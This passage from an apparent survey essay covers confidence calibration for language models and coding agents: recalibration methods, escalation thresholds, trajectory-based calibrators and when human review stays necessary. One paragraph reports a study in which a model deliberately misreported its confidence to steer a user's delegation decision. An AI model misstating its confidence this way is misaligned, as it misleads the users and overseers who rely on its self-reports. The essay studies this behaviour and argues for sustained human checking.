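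Medical training doesn't guarantee good calibration even on short questions. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested models on brief medical judgments. MEDITRON-7B, a medical model, was overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%, while another, MeLLaMA-13B, was much closer to perfect calibration.

None of these experiments trained a model's confidence on exam questions and then tested it in consultations. But they suggest that such training would leave out an important skill, because a model that always receives complete cases gets no practice at noticing what a patient hasn't mentioned.

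Legal and personal advice may also have no correct answer to calibrate against. Lawyers can estimate the chance that a court will accept an argument and eventually check such estimates against rulings. But whether a client should settle also depends on how much the client fears losing, and whether someone should leave a job depends on what they want from life. A model can attach probabilities to the factual parts, but a single confidence figure for the whole recommendation would combine doubt about the facts with doubt about the person's values.

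### How people read a model's confidence

Even a well-calibrated adviser can mislead people who misread its confidence. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges can therefore help if they are based on a signal that tracks accuracy.

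Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist quoted in CMU's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, points out that a furrowed brow or a slow reply can reveal a person's doubt. A chatbot gives few such signs, so users may not be sceptical enough when it confidently says something that seems wrong.

A numerical confidence score is more explicit than a hedge, but it can look more precise than it is. Meyer and colleagues used differently worded but equivalent prompts to ask two models how confident they were in the same answers. If a user had trusted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the change in wording alone would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions about whether to trust an answer. The researchers warn that people may trust a precise figure too much even when it is well calibrated on average.

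When users rely on a model's stated confidence, the model can also have an incentive to misstate it. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model was given its true chance of completing each task and reported its confidence to a user, who then decided whether to delegate. The model misreported its confidence to influence that decision. With real tasks, the manipulation continued and made the reports less informative. More accurate self-assessment would not solve this problem, because the model already had the correct probability when it misreported its confidence.

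## What an agent's self-assessment can be used for

People can use an agent's estimate of its own success to choose which work to check first, to accept work without checking it, or to let the agent decide when to stop and ask for help. Choosing what to check first requires only discrimination. Accepting all work above a fixed confidence threshold requires calibration on that kind of task. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help also requires a sound decision rule.

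### Choosing what to check first

Suppose a team can check only 20 of 100 patches and wants to start with those most likely to fail. The agent's confidence estimates would be equally useful whether they ranged from 90% to 99% or from 5% to 60%, as long as they ranked the patches in the same order.

A badly calibrated estimate can still help an agent choose which tasks to attempt. Before calibration training, the household-chores agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, but it succeeded on 56% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about, compared with 20% overall. Training reduced the ECE without making the agent's confidence better at separating likely successes from likely failures. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before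 training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

The estimate that best ranks an agent's work may also be the worst calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates that agents made before and after a coding task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the two gave an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.44, while taking the lower gave 0.57 and 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. With only 100 tasks, these differences may be chance, but they illustrate why a team should decide how it will use an estimate before choosing one.

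If the team merges the 80 unchecked patches, it is also using the estimate to accept work. It then needs to know how many of those patches are wrong, and it can't work that out from a ranking.

### Accepting work above a fixed confidence

Suppose 30 of the 100 patches are correct, and the team merges every patch that a reviewing agent rates at least 70% likely to succeed. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, heavily overconfident reviewers rated 72% of the wrong patches that highly. At this rate, the team would merge about 50 of the 70 wrong patches. When the reviewers were told to look for bugs, the figure fell to 45%, at which the team would merge about 32.

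Even if all 30 correct patches pass, only 30 of about 80 merged patches work in the first case and 30 of about 62 in the second. For 70% of the merged patches to work, the reviewers could pass at most 12 bad ones. Looking for bugs is a cheap improvement, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, but a reported confidence of 70% would still overstate the share of merged patches that work.

### Letting the agent decide

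An agent that can ask for help needs the same kind of threshold as a model that can abstain. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that asking a person has a fixed cost and that acting costs something only if the agent is wrong. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error).

If a review costs $50 and a bad patch costs $200, the agent should ask for one when it is less than 75% sure its patch is good. If a bad patch costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 95%. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad when they trained routing decisions.

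DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences, then choose whether to act on each prediction or hand it to a person. To study that choice separately from self-assessment, they told the models how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Two models would have handed over most cases even at 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted these thresholds, so a company that switches to a larger version of the same model could get a very different level of caution.

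The researchers then told models that an error was four times as bad as asking. This alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. Fine-tuning on worked calculations that weigh errors against asking made nearly every decision correct, even about films, which the training had left out. These prompts still supplied the accuracy figure, however. Without it, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The decision rule had transferred to a new subject, but the model still relied on the prompt for the right probability.

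Real helpers make mistakes too, and an agent partway through a task still has to pay for the remaining steps if it continues. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes both. If a helper is right with probability *q*, handing over costs *h*, an error costs *L* and the agent has *n* steps left at a cost of *k* each, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

*q* − *h*/*L* + *nk*/*L*.

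If the helper is always right and no steps remain, this threshold equals the earlier one. If the helper is right 90% of the time, a handover costs $50, an error costs $1,000, and the ten remaining steps cost $2 each, the threshold is 87%. The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding.

### Recalibrating on local outcomes

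The usual remedy for confidence that is too high or too low is recalibration on past tasks of the same kind. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested several corrections on 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions from each set.

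*Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 2 turns 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1, into odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. However large the constant, confidence above 50% stays above 50%, so this method cannot fix a model that is usually wrong but whose confidence is always above 50%. The smallest Qwen model got 22% of the TruthfulQA questions right, and its ECE was still 0.28 after the best possible temperature scaling. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log odds, which can move confidence below 50%, and it reduced this model's ECE to 0.06.

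Neither method can create discrimination. Shen proves this for any correction that preserves the order of confidence scores. The answers above a given threshold before the correction are the same ones above the corrected threshold afterwards, so the AUROC and the available trade-offs between answering more and making fewer errors don't change. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that states 80% confidence on every answer and whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. No rescaling of that confidence will reveal which answers to check.

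Recalibrated estimates can therefore be accurate on average but of little practical use. For example, Platt scaling made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for its patches almost perfectly calibrated but left their AUROC at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates were probably close to the model's 35% success rate, so few patches would pass a 70% threshold.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measures how useful a model's stated confidence is for deciding when to answer. Its score averages the result of answering or abstaining over every possible confidence threshold. A right answer with confidence *s* scores *s*, a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), and always abstaining scores 0. A model that is right 30% of the time and always states 92% scores about −0.85. Recalibrating it to 30% prevents nearly all of the harm, but the resulting score of 0.05 is only a sixth of the 0.30 it would get by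 stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

A correction also has to match both the model and the task. In the cases where temperature scaling could work, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with one temperature for all models and tasks, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task. Fitting a temperature to each task hardly helped because the models needed very different corrections. Fitting one to each model would not be enough either, since the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on the misconception questions.

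Shen then chose confidence thresholds on the science questions to keep errors to at most 20% of accepted answers, and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded that limit. The table shows the results with the original confidence and after temperature scaling fitted separately to each task.

| Model | Accepted, original | Wrong among accepted | Accepted, recalibrated | Wrong among accepted |
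|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Recalibration nearly fixed the threshold for Gemma 3 12B, but the recalibrated threshold accepted about a third as many answers. Recalibration did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

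A new task seems to need its own calibration more than a new language does. Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, studied models that choose among fixed options in 27 European languages. On matching questions in 26 of them, the gap between the largest model's confidence and its accuracy varied between languages about as much as it would by chance. Across 11 data sources, the gap ranged from 7 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident about grammar, so pooling the sources partly cancelled these errors. Its ECE was 0.016 when pooled and 0.035 when Imam measured each source separately.

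Thresholds also failed to transfer between two halves of one English benchmark. A threshold set to allow 5% errors on the first half allowed 8.9% on the second. On Swiss court rulings, the model was right 78.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "no". It could decide only 1.5% of those cases while keeping errors to 5%. Imam founded the company that sells these models and does not disclose their training data, but most of these findings are unfavorable to the models.

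How many local outcomes a team needs depends on how much assurance it wants. If the agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. With 25 successes, that limit is 11%. Showing that the error rate is below 10% takes 29 successes, below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299. Any error increases the number of cases needed, and so does trying several thresholds on the same data. With 200 outcomes each, Shen could certify a 20% error limit for only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task, and a 10% limit for none. One combination, Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, had an error rate of only 8.1% in later testing.

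Weaker guarantees need less data. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), thresholds set on an easier dataset led to several times the intended error rate on a harder one for two models. Using 25 marked examples from the harder dataset was enough to bring the error rate back under control. That method limits the error rate on average over many possible sets of examples, so a team could still get a higher error rate than intended with its particular set.

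The team also has to repeat this work when the model changes. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning worsened calibration in 112 of 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, and improved it in the other 104, so a team could not have relied on the old correction or predicted the direction of its error.

### Calibrators that read the whole trajectory

Recalibration can't add information, so some researchers extract more from the agent's work. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. The method summarizes the token probabilities from every step of an attempt in 48 numbers, including how unsure the model was in its first and last steps and how sharply its confidence changed between steps. A simple statistical model, fitted to past attempts, converts these numbers into a probability of success. On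 a set of expert science questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence.

The researchers also tested calibrators on tasks that were not used to fit them. The last row of the table is for GAIA, a set of difficult assistant tasks that require planning and tools. All rows use the version of the calibrator that selects the most useful of the 48 numbers.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the test task | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the test task |
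|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven datasets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The calibrator fitted on the MMLU-Pro exam ranked answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted on Humanity's Last Exam itself, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points. A team could have used it to choose which answers to check, but not to decide whether to accept an answer.

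A calibrator fitted on seven datasets was better calibrated on GAIA than one fitted on GAIA itself, which is the most encouraging result for a general-purpose calibrator. But its ranking was worse, and its Brier score of 0.245 is hardly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

Such a calibrator can also become less reliable when developers retrain the agent. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted calibrators to a model that answered questions with tools, then applied them to the same model after further reinforcement learning. The AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.675 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration, and from 0.745 to 0.491, about chance, for a method based on internal activations. This happened partly because the retrained model reasoned differently, even when it reached the same answers from the same evidence.

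Agreement among five repeated final answers still indicated which answers were likely to be right, so Ren and colleagues used it to reorder the calibrator's scores without any marked outcomes from the new model. Their method averaged an AUROC of 0.721 across four datasets. But it keeps the old conversion from scores to probabilities, so a team that wants to accept work above a threshold would still need marked outcomes from the new model.

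Other calibrators work better after such changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate calibrator on examples from several stages of a model's training. The calibrator had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 and an ECE of 0.09 to 0.12 when moved between versions of the model. It also transferred from mathematics to factual questions.

A calibrator that works for most agents can still fail for a particular one. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a program that stops a coding agent early when the result looks at least 95% certain. Cao tested it on ten models, each time leaving the tested model out of the program's training. The program's errors were similar across most models, but it overestimated GPT-5-mini's successes by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's failures by about 11, even after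 Cao corrected for the models' different success rates. Tests on a second benchmark did not confirm either error, so both errors may be specific to the original tasks.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may also give more useful information. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, though choosing the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on recalling facts, where a wrong answer may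 take no more effort than a right one.

Some of this advantage may come from a poor method of asking about confidence. When the researchers had GPT 5.2 mini list several answers with a confidence for each, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its ability rating. They also pooled different kinds of task, which can inflate AUROC. But the effort and ability ratings largely still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty.

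Thinking about effort before answering also improved some models' decisions to abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer when the prompt only allowed it to abstain, 35% when it first considered its confidence, and 39% when it first considered effort. Gemini 3 Flash gave informative ratings but still answered almost everything. A team would have to fit effort ratings to outcomes on its own tasks before using them to accept work, because a rating of 8 is not a probability. The experiment used single questions, and results may differ on long agentic tasks.

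### When outcomes are frequent, and when they are not

Relying on an agent's self-assessment is easiest to justify where people check results often and mistakes do little harm. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes a system at Google that skips bugs it is unlikely to fix and discards patches that look wrong before a developer sees them. On 174 bugs reported by people, the two filters together raised the success rate by up to 39 percentage points. Developers still review the remaining patches, so a bad patch that gets through mostly wastes their time, and the team can use the result of each review to recalibrate the filters.

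*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, proposing that independent agents review other agents' code and that people step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk. It argues that human review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write and adds little assurance. But if people look only at flagged changes, they will never learn how often the unflagged ones are wrong, so a company that adopted this scheme would have to keep checking a random sample of accepted work.

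A team recalibrating an agent would also need to check the agent's work with more than tests. In *SecProbe* (2026), security experts judged 8 of 100 patches incomplete although they had passed every test. If the same rate applied to an agent recalibrated on test results, a patch with a 90% chance of passing would have only about an 83% chance of being a full repair.

The case against relying on an agent's self-assessment is strongest when decisions are rare, results are delayed or mistakes are expensive. An agent that makes one important decision a week would need almost six years without a mistake to show that its error rate is below 1%, and its developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Advice about a pension may take decades to prove right or wrong. Expensive mistakes also require stronger evidence. If a wrong bank transfer would lose $5 million and a person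 can check it for $500, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.99% sure. Showing that its error rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 transfers without an error, so it is better to have a person check every one.
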